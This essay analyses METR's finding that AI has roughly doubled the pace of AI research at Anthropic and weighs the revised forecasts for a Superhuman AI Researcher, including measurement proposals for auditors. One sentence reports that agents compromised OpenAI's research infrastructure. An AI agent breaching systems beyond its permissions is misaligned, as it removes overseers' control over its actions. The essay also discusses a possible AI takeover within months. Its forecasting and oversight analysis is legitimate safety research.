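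According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Their judgement that the factor was about 2 is more persuasive than it would be if they had predicted it. Anthropic could still have shown them a favourable selection of data, since it could decline individual requests, but Brinsa reports that the access went beyond what METR had expected.

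The public evidence makes some acceleration at Anthropic likely. The claim that AI causes most of that acceleration depends much more on trusting METR.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was writing a large majority of the code the company merged, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). It also said that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI.

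METR read a private version of the same risk report, in which Anthropic was less sure. The central estimate of the acceleration was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

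METR's criticism is fair. The index's 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03, so the public wording implied a clear margin that did not exist. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

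Anthropic's evidence had been considerably weaker in February, when it argued that its models posed very little risk of automating research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that argument relied heavily on a survey of 16 employees and on other evidence that Anthropic did not publish. In its original review, METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence either way, because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based its conclusion on other evidence, such as its own tests of the model.

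METR's most relevant criticism was that Anthropic's argument addressed whether AI could fully automate research, when AI might accelerate research substantially long before that. The November assessment suggests that this acceleration has now happened.

### How much help would double the pace?

Cotra's estimate that a doubled pace implies a labour uplift of about 10 depends on assumptions that are each reasonable, but small changes to several of them change the result substantially.

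If AI caused all of the acceleration, and software had supplied half of the earlier growth, the rate of software progress would have to triple. If AI caused only 80% of the acceleration, as METR guesses, the rate would have to rise by a factor of 2.6. That factor drops to 2.2 if software had supplied two thirds of the earlier growth instead of half.

With equal weights on labour and experiment compute, a factor of 2.6 requires a labour uplift of 2.6², or about 7. If labour's weight is a third, as in some estimates based on research spending, the required uplift is 2.6³, or about 18. The table shows the same calculation for other values of the overall acceleration, with AI's share at 80% and software's at 50%.

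| Overall acceleration | Labour uplift, equal weights | Labour uplift, one third of the weight on labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 6.8 | 18 |
| 3 | 18 | 74 |

The table also assumes that labour can replace compute fairly easily (a ρ of 0). At the ρ of −0.4 that critics at Epoch AI prefer, a 2.6-fold speed-up of software requires an uplift of about 12 instead of 7. At a ρ of −1, that speed-up would be impossible because the limit is twofold. METR's central estimate is therefore some evidence against the strictest version of the compute objection, although an overall acceleration of 1.4 would be compatible even with that version.

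Cotra's last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If software efficiency used to triple every year, six months at 2.6 times that pace would make software about 2.4 times as efficient as it would otherwise have been. The extra labour this requires depends on β in the growth equation. With the AI Futures Project's December median of 0.315, the required uplift rises from about 7 to about 12. With a β of 0.72, equivalent to returns to research of 1.39, it rises to about 24.

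An uplift of 10 is a sensible central value, but given METR's uncertainty, the true value could be anywhere from about 2 to more than 70. The derivation supports the claim that researchers are getting a great deal of help much better than it supports any particular number.

### What staff report

In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. They voted by choosing emoji on Slack. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Employees who don't use the model much may not have voted, and the question doesn't make clear whether a task counts as a gain if the employee would never have done it without AI.

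Earlier self-reports were lower but rose quickly. A thread posted by the forum user wunan gives a median of 2 and a mean of over 3 among heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5. The mean is higher because a few people reported very large gains, so it is a poor measure of a typical employee's gain. In the spring of 2026, staff reported about 4 for Claude Mythos Preview.

Outside researchers doubted these numbers. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research argues that an uplift of 4, taken literally, means Anthropic would be equally well off if it lost its AI but its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood Research considered this very unlikely at the time, and said that believing it would radically shorten its timelines. If coding takes up half of someone's work and AI makes only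 that half four times as fast, their overall uplift is only 1.6, so staff who answered honestly about coding could overstate the uplift to their work as a whole.

Counts of code have the same weakness. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. Kwa (2026) nevertheless infers from it that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. For example, if code and other work have equal weight in research, and other work stays the same, eight times the code multiplies output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Kwa has to assume that a line of code is as useful and concise as it was before 2025. AI often writes longer code than people do. If half the lines added nothing, the same calculation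 would give 2. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

OpenAI's figures are an even weaker measure of progress. The company reported that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months. This shows how much its staff use AI agents, but not how much the agents help them. A company could run many more agents because they are useful, or because it has found no better way to complete a difficult task than to attempt it many times.

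### What the trials found

Randomised trials avoid the problem of self-reports by timing the work. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks, and it randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. The developers took 19% longer with AI (interval 2% to 39%), although they believed it had made them faster. The models they used are now well over a year old.

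METR (2026) later repeated the experiment and found speed-ups of between 1.04 and 1.2, but had little confidence in these estimates. The mix of participants had changed because METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50 and because the keenest AI users were reluctant to take part. Timing had also become unreliable, since a developer may set several agents to work at once and do something else while they run. METR thought developers were probably faster with AI than a year earlier, but called its data "only very weak evidence" about the size of the change.

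A few months later, METR (2026) surveyed people about how much AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median answers were 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the question. METR expected the effect on speed to be larger, since people use AI most for work that would otherwise not have been worth doing. Respondents put the effect on value at 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, and expected 2.5x by March 2027.

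The trial of early 2025 suggests how far such answers might be off. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, which is a speedup factor of 0.84. If the two groups are comparable, an estimate of 1.3 for the same period is too high by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the 12 from Anthropic's polls by 1.5 still leaves about 8. But nobody knows whether people will keep exaggerating by the same factor as AI improves, and those who now supervise many agents may find it harder to estimate how long the work would have taken them alone.

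The table makes the different results easier to compare by running Cotra's first steps backwards, from labour uplift to the overall pace. The calculation again uses the assumptions that software supplied half of earlier growth and that labour and experiment compute matter equally. It leaves out the extra labour needed as ideas get harder to find, so the right-hand column is somewhat too high.

| Evidence | Labour uplift | Overall acceleration this would produce |
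|---|---|---|
| METR's later developer experiment | 1.04–1.2 | 1.01–1.05 |
| METR's survey, for March 2026 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Anthropic's survey on Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Anthropic's Slack polls, October 2026 | 12 | 2.2 |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in date, people and models. The developers in the experiment used public tools on their own projects, while Anthropic's researchers had stronger internal models and could run them on a much larger scale. The early 2025 trial therefore shouldn't be used as evidence against an acceleration in late 2026. It is still good evidence that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, so METR's index matters more than the polls.

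### Naam's objection

Ramez Naam compares METR-style tests with real work at OpenAI and Google in the most detailed case against charts of this kind. His comparison suggests that benchmarks exaggerate both what AI can do and how fast it is improving.

METR's assessment answers only part of this. Its evidence came from inside a company and included measurements of training, interviews and records of AI use, so the claim of a faster pace doesn't rest on public benchmarks alone. The assessment also gives some reason to think that AI can speed up research even if it does badly at the real work covered by Naam's data. Much of AI research consists of tasks with a clear result, such as implementing an idea, running an experiment or making a training run cheaper. AI could speed these up a great deal while people still decided what to try.

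METR does not answer Naam on work that is hard to specify. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, and METR limits its main conclusion to such tasks. Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast on those tasks but no faster than before on work that is hard to specify. Naam's data cannot settle this either, because they cover a few months at two other companies. Anthropic could test it by giving each new internal model the same set of the company's past projects, including badly specified ones, and reporting how many the model completes to the standard staff would accept from a colleague.

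## How far should the measured speed-up move forecasts?

Five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, the AI Futures Project made its forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher at least a year earlier. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest in the group, had given even odds of this milestone before 2029. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues all thought it would probably arrive during 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They named METR's report as their biggest single reason. They said they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, though probably none that would change the main conclusions.

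The group had published full probability distributions in August, and the new evidence fitted them badly. Even Kokotajlo's, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that by November AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR's figures implied.

### From a doubled pace to a figure of 1.7

Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone now makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. They based this on METR's report that the pace had doubled and its guess that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has risen by a factor of 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the rise, AI adds 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 to a historical pace of 1, for a total of about 1.7.

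The result depends on two uncertain numbers, the 1.9-fold acceleration and the 80% share of it attributed to AI. Outsiders can check the first much better than the second. At the ends of METR's plausible range for the acceleration, 1.3 and 3, the same calculation gives 1.24 and 2.6. If AI caused only half of a 1.9-fold acceleration, the result would be 1.45.

Kokotajlo's August inputs help explain why 1.7 was such a surprise. In the forecast that Lifland and colleagues published that month, he put coding uplift at 2 and expected the excess over 1 to double every five months. That implies an uplift of about 2.5 by early November. Even if AI had sped up all research labour that much, not just coding, overall progress would be only about 1.3 times as fast, assuming that labour and experiment compute matter equally and that software supplied half of earlier growth. On the same assumptions, a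 factor of 1.7 requires a labour uplift of almost 6.

The group also compared the figure with the AI 2027 scenario, in which a company using AI makes a week and a half's worth of algorithmic progress in a week. Algorithmic progress is only part of overall progress, and an improvement doesn't show up in a new model until after another training run, so the group used its simulation to reproduce the scenario's rough trend. In the simulation, overall progress reached 1.7 times its historical pace in about April 2027, so the real acceleration appears to be five months ahead of the scenario's.

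"Five months ahead" describes how much AI speeds up progress, but AI could still be well behind the scenario in the length of real task it can handle. Naam calculates that the scenario's time horizons at 80% success are more than 110 times as long as those OpenAI and Google have measured on real work inside the companies. Impossible tasks could explain part of that gap, but probably not all of it.

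### Six methods and their dates

Lifland and colleagues used several simple extrapolations as well as their full simulation.

| Method | What it extends or simulates | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's research taste, at the recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Self-reported uplift | Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
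| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | The growing gain in uplift from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | A software intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | The full simulation, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

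The research taste method is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. It assumes that progress stays at its recent pace until AI's taste is good enough. The two dates differ because only one calculation allows for uncertainty in the inputs. July 2027 is eight months after the update. At the pace before October 2025, the same progress would take about 15 months, which gives a date in early 2028, still well before the end of 2028. The acceleration therefore explains only part of the early date, and much of the result depends on how good the group assumes AI's taste already is.

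Self-reported uplift gives the latest date. The group fitted an exponential to the reports and thinks that curve may be too cautious, because AI could speed up its own improvement. But it also thinks the reports may be too optimistic, and it is hard to say which error is larger.

The automation-level method uses an Anthropic chart that sorts research tasks by how much of the work AI does. Narayanan points out that level 5, the highest, is still at 0%, and doubts that reaching 100% on such a chart would bring an intelligence explosion. AI already writes nearly all the code in many software teams, yet they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. He expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is hard to specify but essential. If he is right, AI could do every task on Anthropic's list before there is a Superhuman AI Researcher, a milestone reached only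 when a company needs no human researchers.

The method based on index points assumes that each extra point of capability now raises uplift by a larger factor than earlier points did. To illustrate this with staff reports, suppose uplift was 1 in February 2025, 4 in April 2026 and 12 in October 2026. A Chinese news report on the update, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), states that Anthropic's index grew by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and has grown by 29 a year since. The first rise in uplift then took about 24 points, or 6% per point, and the second took about 14 points, or 8% per point. The group extended its own estimate of this increase in a straight line. It got December 2027 by accepting the staff reports and July 2027 by assuming that AI had given no meaningful help a year earlier. The second assumption fits the whole speed-up into one year, so the gain per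 point rises faster.

In Davidson's toy model, superintelligence is about a year away, but only if a software intelligence explosion happens. The model assumes the explosion, so its result is not evidence about whether one will happen.

### How filtering works

The full simulation includes something the simple extrapolations leave out, which is that further automation will change the pace again. To bring it into line with METR's figures, the group kept the August model and its ranges for the inputs, and filtered the runs:

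1. Run the usual Monte Carlo simulation.
2. In each run, look up how much AI is speeding up overall progress in November 2026.
3. Discard every run in which that number does not match 1.7.
4. Find the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher among the runs that remain.

The answer is February 2027. With Kokotajlo's distribution, fewer than 400 of every 10,000 runs would have had an acceleration of 1.7 or more.

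The date is so early because, in the median remaining run, AI's research taste already matched that of a median human researcher in September 2026. In the December 2025 version of the model, with Kokotajlo's inputs, AI did not reach that level until May 2030. Researchers can therefore check what the filter implies against AI's current research taste. The early evidence is mixed, since AI did better in P-Zero Research's tests of research taste than at designing evaluations for METR.

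The group then added a second condition, that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026. This made the forecast later, even though 1.2 is also evidence that AI was helping. Most runs that reach 1.7 in November are below 1.2 in May and rise very steeply in between. The second condition removes those runs and keeps the ones with slower growth.

For example, if the speed-up's excess over 1 grew from 0.1 to 0.7 in those six months, it doubled about every 2.1 months. If it grew from 0.2 to 0.7, it doubled about every 3.3 months. If the milestone is AI making progress ten times as fast, and the doubling time stays constant, the first case reaches it in July 2027 and the second in November 2027. A difference of 0.1 in the estimate for May, when the effect was hard to measure, therefore moves the date by four months.

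### When the model had almost ruled the result out

METR's figure is uncertain, but the filter treats it as exact. Suppose, for illustration, that 4% of runs have an acceleration near 1.7 and the other 96% have one near 1.2, and that METR would be five times as likely to report its figure if the true value were 1.7 as if it were 1.2. By Bayes' rule, the fast runs get a weight of 4 × 5 = 20 and the slow ones a weight of 96, so the probability of the fast runs rises from 4% to 20/116, or about 17%, whereas the filter raises it to 100%. Someone who fully trusted the August model would have concluded that METR had probably overestimated the acceleration.

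Few people would trust the model that much, and their doubt creates a worse problem for the February date. Suppose that the 1.7 is correct and that, before November, a forecaster saw an 80% chance that the model was sound and a 20% chance that it missed something important. An acceleration of 1.7 had a 4% chance if the model was sound and a 40% chance if it was flawed. The joint probabilities were therefore 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032 and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so observing 1.7 lowers the chance that the model is sound from 80% to 0.032/0.112, or about 29%. Because 1.7 was so unlikely under the model, observing it is mainly evidence against the model, and so a reason to distrust any date calculated from the few runs that fit.

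Those runs are extreme. To reach 1.7 so soon, a run usually needs fast values for several inputs at once, and those values also speed up everything afterwards. If something the model leaves out caused the acceleration in November, the acceleration is much weaker evidence about how good AI's research taste is or how quickly it will improve.

Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause by considering different input values and changes to the model's structure, but they called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. The first of their leading candidates concerns coding by AI that is close to an Automated Coder. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also lists a stronger coding uplift than expected among the possible causes, along with better performance at AI research.

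If coding help is worth more than the model assumed, progress could reach 1.7 times its old pace while AI's taste is still mediocre, and the wait for a Superhuman AI Researcher could be much longer than three months. If AI's taste is better than expected, the February date is easier to believe. The filter mostly leads to the explanation that taste is better, because better taste is one of the main ways a run of the existing model can reach 1.7 in time.

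### How much the methods share

Most of the dates fall in 2027, but the methods do not independently confirm one another. The research taste extrapolation is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, and the group used the filtered runs to judge which of its settings were plausible. The staff reports of uplift and the automation chart both come from Anthropic, and the filter uses METR's study of the same company. One version of the index-point method uses those staff reports as input, and the other assumes the speed-up happened within the last year.

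A single mistake could therefore make several dates too early. If reinforcement learning gave Anthropic's models a temporary boost during 2026, it would have raised the recent pace of progress, the 1.7 figure and probably the share of tasks that AI could do. The estimate based on self-reported uplift depends least on the capabilities index and gives the latest of the six dates, even though staff have good reason to exaggerate. The cluster of dates in the second half of 2027 probably provides as much evidence as one or two independent estimates.

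### Other explanations for the faster pace

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist offers an explanation of the speed-up in which AI labour plays little part. On Epoch AI's index, the best models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced models trained to reason at length by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's models accelerated then, but Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor in late 2025 and have progressed roughly linearly since. Each company has doubled its pace once, and nobody attributed OpenAI's doubling to help from AI agents, which were too weak at the time. Anthropic may simply have scaled up the same kind of training later.

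This explanation fits the public data at least as well as METR's does. A feedback loop should make progress keep accelerating, whereas a new training method could change the pace once and then leave it steady. But a year of noisy scores can hardly distinguish these two patterns, and Anthropic redacted the evidence that might distinguish them.

A jump combined with faster growth is also possible. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph without the Sonnet models and found that a jump with Claude Mythos Preview, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace, matched the points quite well. If AI caused 80% of that faster growth, it would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.5 instead of 1.7. The fit is informal and uses few points, but a filter set at 1.5 would keep more ordinary runs.

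Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, suspects that more computing power for experiments explains the measured speed-up. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation but, according to Tadepalli, did not rule out experiment compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips, so he finds it very likely that Anthropic did. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, doubling experiment compute relative to the old trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

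The table shows what doubling the pace would require, again assuming that labour and experiment compute matter equally and that software supplied half of earlier growth. Software progress must then triple, so the labour uplift multiplied by the factor by which experiment compute increases must equal 9.

| Experiment compute, relative to its old trend | Labour uplift needed | Overall acceleration from that uplift alone |
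|---|---|---|
| On trend | 9 | 2.0 |
| Twice as much | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Three times as much | 3 | 1.4 |

Tadepalli expects experiment compute to be about as important as AI labour, which corresponds to the last row. That row implies that experiment compute grew far above trend at a company whose computing power was already growing quickly, and no public data confirm this. But even twice as much experiment compute would noticeably reduce AI's part in the acceleration. It would also matter for the future, because Anthropic has a limited number of chips it can move from other uses to experiments.

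He also thinks the uplifts that staff report are too high to believe. If AI made every researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, to losing its best models. The 98% figure is consistent with a team's useful research speed rising with the square root of its size, since keeping one researcher in fifty would then divide that speed by about seven. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to use the best current models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this into an uplift of about 1.3 and an overall acceleration of 1.10 to 1.12.

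OpenAI's question asked for a comparison with an older AI, not with working unaided, so 1.3 understates the total uplift. But the gain over a model from late 2025 is close to the right measure for explaining a recent change of pace, because METR dates the acceleration to October 2025. The survey is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI's researchers had not received anything like a tenfold boost since then. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic, whose models and working methods may differ.

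Google DeepMind's recent progress is weaker evidence. Its new Gemini models have caught up with the leaders on benchmarks. Tadepalli thinks this should not have happened if better internal models were decisive. But DeepMind might have had more computing power or similar help from its own AI, so its recovery is better evidence about whether a lead lasts than about how much AI speeds up research.

### What other forecasters concluded

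Forecasters who accept METR's finding still disagree about what it implies. Davidson now thinks it much more likely that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more likely that an intelligence explosion will follow. He breaks the feedback loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort makes AI better. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed, but he has changed his view of the second only slightly. The doubled pace is evidence against the strictest compute bottlenecks, but others could appear later, especially if new algorithms help only in ever larger training runs.

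In an earlier version of the post, Davidson argued that people who doubt that AI labour caused the speed-up should raise their estimate of the third link instead, since some part of the loop must be stronger than they thought. This doesn't follow if the cause was experiment compute, which a company adds from outside the loop. A temporary gain from reinforcement learning would also be weak evidence about the returns to later research.

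Cotra calls METR's report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She argues that better AI should increasingly speed up researchers, and that if this compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. But by her own reasoning, the speed-up has to keep growing just to maintain the present pace of progress, because ideas get harder to find, so compounding requires it to grow even faster.

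Paul Christiano, who argued in 2018 for a continuous takeoff, reached a similar date. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano thinks very rapid progress is close and that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, though he does not put the chance of a takeover in that time above one half. He wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better.

Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks the updates go in the right direction, but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. Past observations are noisy, and a small error in the rate at which progress accelerates can shift the forecast date a lot. He considers much of the November shift overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already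 described a similar pace. When he first read METR's report, he took the absence of any observed bottleneck to be one of its central findings.

Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind mainly for other reasons. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, he cites AI's rapid advance in mathematics as a major one. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He had earlier put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. The progress in mathematics is partly separate evidence, since it does not come from Anthropic's index. But proofs are easy to check, so this progress does not show how well AI will do at work that is hard to score.

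Ege Erdil stayed much closer to the older forecasts. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI better than any human expert. His median forecast for full automation was 2040.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
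| Lifland and colleagues | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Cotra | Superintelligence | Within a year, if the acceleration compounds |
| Christiano | AI takeover | Possible within 6–12 months |
| Tadepalli | Superintelligence | Unlikely in 2027 |
| Patel | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
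| Erdil | Intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Forecasters disagree somewhat less than they seem to, because they are forecasting different events. Erdil could accept that a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive early and still expect full automation to take much longer. Tadepalli stresses that people with long timelines often expect the delay to come after AI research is automated, for instance because AI must gather data in other fields before it can match the experts there. METR studied only AI research, and mainly tasks with a clear goal, so its report has no direct evidence about that later step. The report should therefore move forecasts for a Superhuman AI Researcher more than forecasts for Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Lifland and colleagues can put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 as high as 65% only by assuming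 that it follows a Superhuman AI Researcher within months.

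## What could tell a short window from a long one, and how early?

Many of the most striking figures about AI research in 2026 fit a short window and a long one equally well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was running coding agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Forecasters would predict a rise like that whether they expected superintelligence within two years of automated research, or expected AI to take over the routine work, make research a few times faster, and then be held up by experiments for fifteen years.

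Faster progress alone does not distinguish a short window from a long one. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since models trained to reason at length arrived in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training. The scores have followed a straight line since then, which fits nostalgebraist's explanation, a one-off change in training, better than it fits a strengthening feedback loop. Epoch AI also looked for acceleration on four measures and found it on three. The fourth is based on WeirdML, a test that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Companies have not focused their reinforcement learning on that setting, so a change in training may explain why progress sped up only on the other three.

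Todd lists four possible causes of a jump like the one with Claude Mythos Preview: a fluke, an unusually large increase in training compute, general agentic skill, and AI speeding up research. A fluke or a one-off increase in compute would produce only a single jump. General agentic skill should lead to continued acceleration, but mainly on agentic tasks. Only the last cause, AI speeding up research, involves the feedback loop. To tell a short window from a long one, observers need evidence about whether that loop is getting stronger, and at least four kinds of evidence could appear before the window closes.

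### Uplift from one model to the next

If a short window is coming, labour uplift should keep rising with each major model, and by enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this requires research to become 15% more productive per index point, although other assumptions would halve that threshold.

If uplift levelled off over two or three models while benchmark scores kept rising, that would count against a short window, because it would suggest that the remaining human work had become the bottleneck. OpenAI publishes a figure that could give early warning of this. Over six months in 2026, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. If that share stays high for tasks of the same length as models improve, supervision is probably limiting uplift.

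The main alternative explanation for rising uplift is that staff produce more output but not much more value. Kwa considers the possibility that AI makes people over 20 times faster at writing low-stakes code worth only 5–20% as much as normal code. Twenty times as much code at a tenth of the value would be worth only twice as much in total. Trials can also understate uplift. In METR's later developer experiment, 30–50% of the developers surveyed had withheld some tasks from the study because they did not want to do them without AI. As AI improves, people will probably withhold more tasks, so measured uplift could level off while actual uplift kept rising.

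Companies would also have to report the pace of progress separately from uplift, because nobody knows how to convert one into the other. Kwa guesses that an uplift of 3.5 would double overall progress. Redwood Research guesses that doubling it would take an uplift of about 5, but takes a statement by Anthropic to imply about 40.

### Software gains without more chips

If a software intelligence explosion is possible, software efficiency should keep improving at least as fast as before even in a year when a company adds few chips. If software progress slowed soon after growth in computing power slowed, that would be strong evidence against a short window, especially if new methods helped only in ever larger training runs.

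Companies rarely provide this test, because they want all the chips they can get and can move them around. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra models to research environments with higher security. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on those models fell 59.2%. But researchers used 17.2% more computing power on other models, replacing about 85% of what was lost. A restriction on one model therefore shows very little about how research would go with less computing power overall.

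If software gains did continue, observers would still have to rule out two other explanations. The company might have moved chips from customers or final training runs to experiments, so that experiment compute kept growing while the total did not. Or it might still be benefiting from methods it found while computing power was growing fast. Observers could rule out the second only if the gains lasted longer than one or two training runs. Randomised trials of labour and compute inside a company could give an answer sooner.

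### Time between generations

Generation time is also likely to shrink if the window is short, but release dates are a poor guide to it. Suppose a company used to release a model every six months that scored 8 points higher than the last one, and now releases a model every three months that scores 4 points higher. It is still progressing at the same rate. A better measure is the time from the day staff start using a model for research to the day they start using a successor that the first model substantially helped to build. Observers also need to know how much better the successor is.

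The clearest evidence against a short window would be that generation time stayed near the length of a training run and gains per generation did not grow. A company that gained 8 points every four months, for example, would gain 24 points this year and 24 the next. A fixed generation time alone is weaker evidence, because takeoff can still be fast if each generation brings a bigger gain than the last.

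A generation can also take a long time for reasons unrelated to what AI can do. On 20 July OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Such pauses lengthen a generation, so anyone comparing generation times should record them.

### Research taste

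In the AI Futures Project's simulations, the fastest takeoffs usually depend on research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. If the project is right, each new AI model should choose experiments that yield more than the last model's did, and its choices should soon be better than the best human researcher's. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes an early test in which AI predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases outperformed human experts.

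An AI might do well on such a test because it saw the results in training. Testers can rule this out by using ideas with unpublished results. The test would still measure the ability to choose between two ideas that somebody else proposed, which is easier than finding a good one.

Forecasters can also easily mistake more experiments for better ones. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the company's computing power had grown a great deal too. With more chips, researchers will make more discoveries even if they don't choose better experiments. A company could separate the effect of better choices from that of more experiments by allowing AI and human researchers the same number of experiments, assigning projects to them at random, and comparing the results.

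A short window would look less likely if AI kept improving at coding while people still had to choose what to work on. OpenAI reports that high-level planning is still a very small fraction of what its agents write. This is weak evidence that people still make these choices, because a plan may take only a few sentences and matter more than thousands of lines of code. Better evidence would be how often researchers overrule an AI's proposals, and whether projects go worse when they don't.

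### How far one sign should move a forecast

Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives a short window a 30% chance and then learns that uplift at a leading company has doubled again in six months. Suppose also that this had an 80% chance of happening if the window will be short and a 40% chance if it will be long, since a new training method or optimistic staff could produce the same figure. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.4, or 2, so the odds go from 30:70 to 60:70 and the probability of a short window rises to 46%.

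Most of the observation's value comes from ruling out other explanations. If an auditor had already excluded them, the observation might have had only a 10% chance under a long window, which would make the ratio 8 and the probability 77%.

If uplift had failed to double, the ratio in the original example would be 0.2/0.6, or one third, and the probability would fall to 12.5%. The forecaster should probably lower it by less if a short window might depend on an ability AI does not have yet, such as learning from far fewer examples. In that case, a model's failure to start an explosion would show only that this model was not good enough, and the next one might be.

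Four signs with a likelihood ratio of 2 each would raise the probability from 30% to 87% if they were independent, but they probably are not. For example, a better reinforcement learning method could raise uplift and improve research taste at the same time, and the two signs together would then provide little more evidence than one.

### What companies could measure, and who could see it

Chan and colleagues proposed fourteen metrics in March 2026 and argued that they are most useful together. Some are fairly easy to collect, such as headcount, how computing power is divided between uses, and the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of people. Others take more work because they require tracking how researchers spend their time or running trials that compare people with AI.

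They recommend that companies track most of the metrics internally and that governments set up confidential reporting for a few, including the division of computing power and the use of AI in high-stakes decisions. Independent researchers would estimate headcount and computing power from public sources, as some already do.

In September, Chan and colleagues went further in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* and asked policymakers to consider requiring companies to send standardised reports to governments and outside auditors. The reports could cover the fraction of research contributions that AI produces, the growth of algorithmic efficiency, and the breakdown of research spending that Cunningham and colleagues also want. Chan and colleagues also suggest placing auditors inside some companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at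 power plants. They find that current reporting rules either do not adequately cover AI that companies use for their own research or do not specify which indicators to report.

| Sign | Useful measurements | Who could see them |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift | Surveys, researchers' use of time, trials with and without AI | The company, and auditors it admits |
| Software gains without more chips | Algorithmic efficiency; computing power used for experiments, training and customers | The company; governments, if it reports in confidence; outsiders as rough estimates |
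| Generation time | The date staff began using each model, and its score | The company, and auditors it admits |
| Research taste | Tests on unpublished ideas; how often people overrule AI | The company, and auditors it admits |

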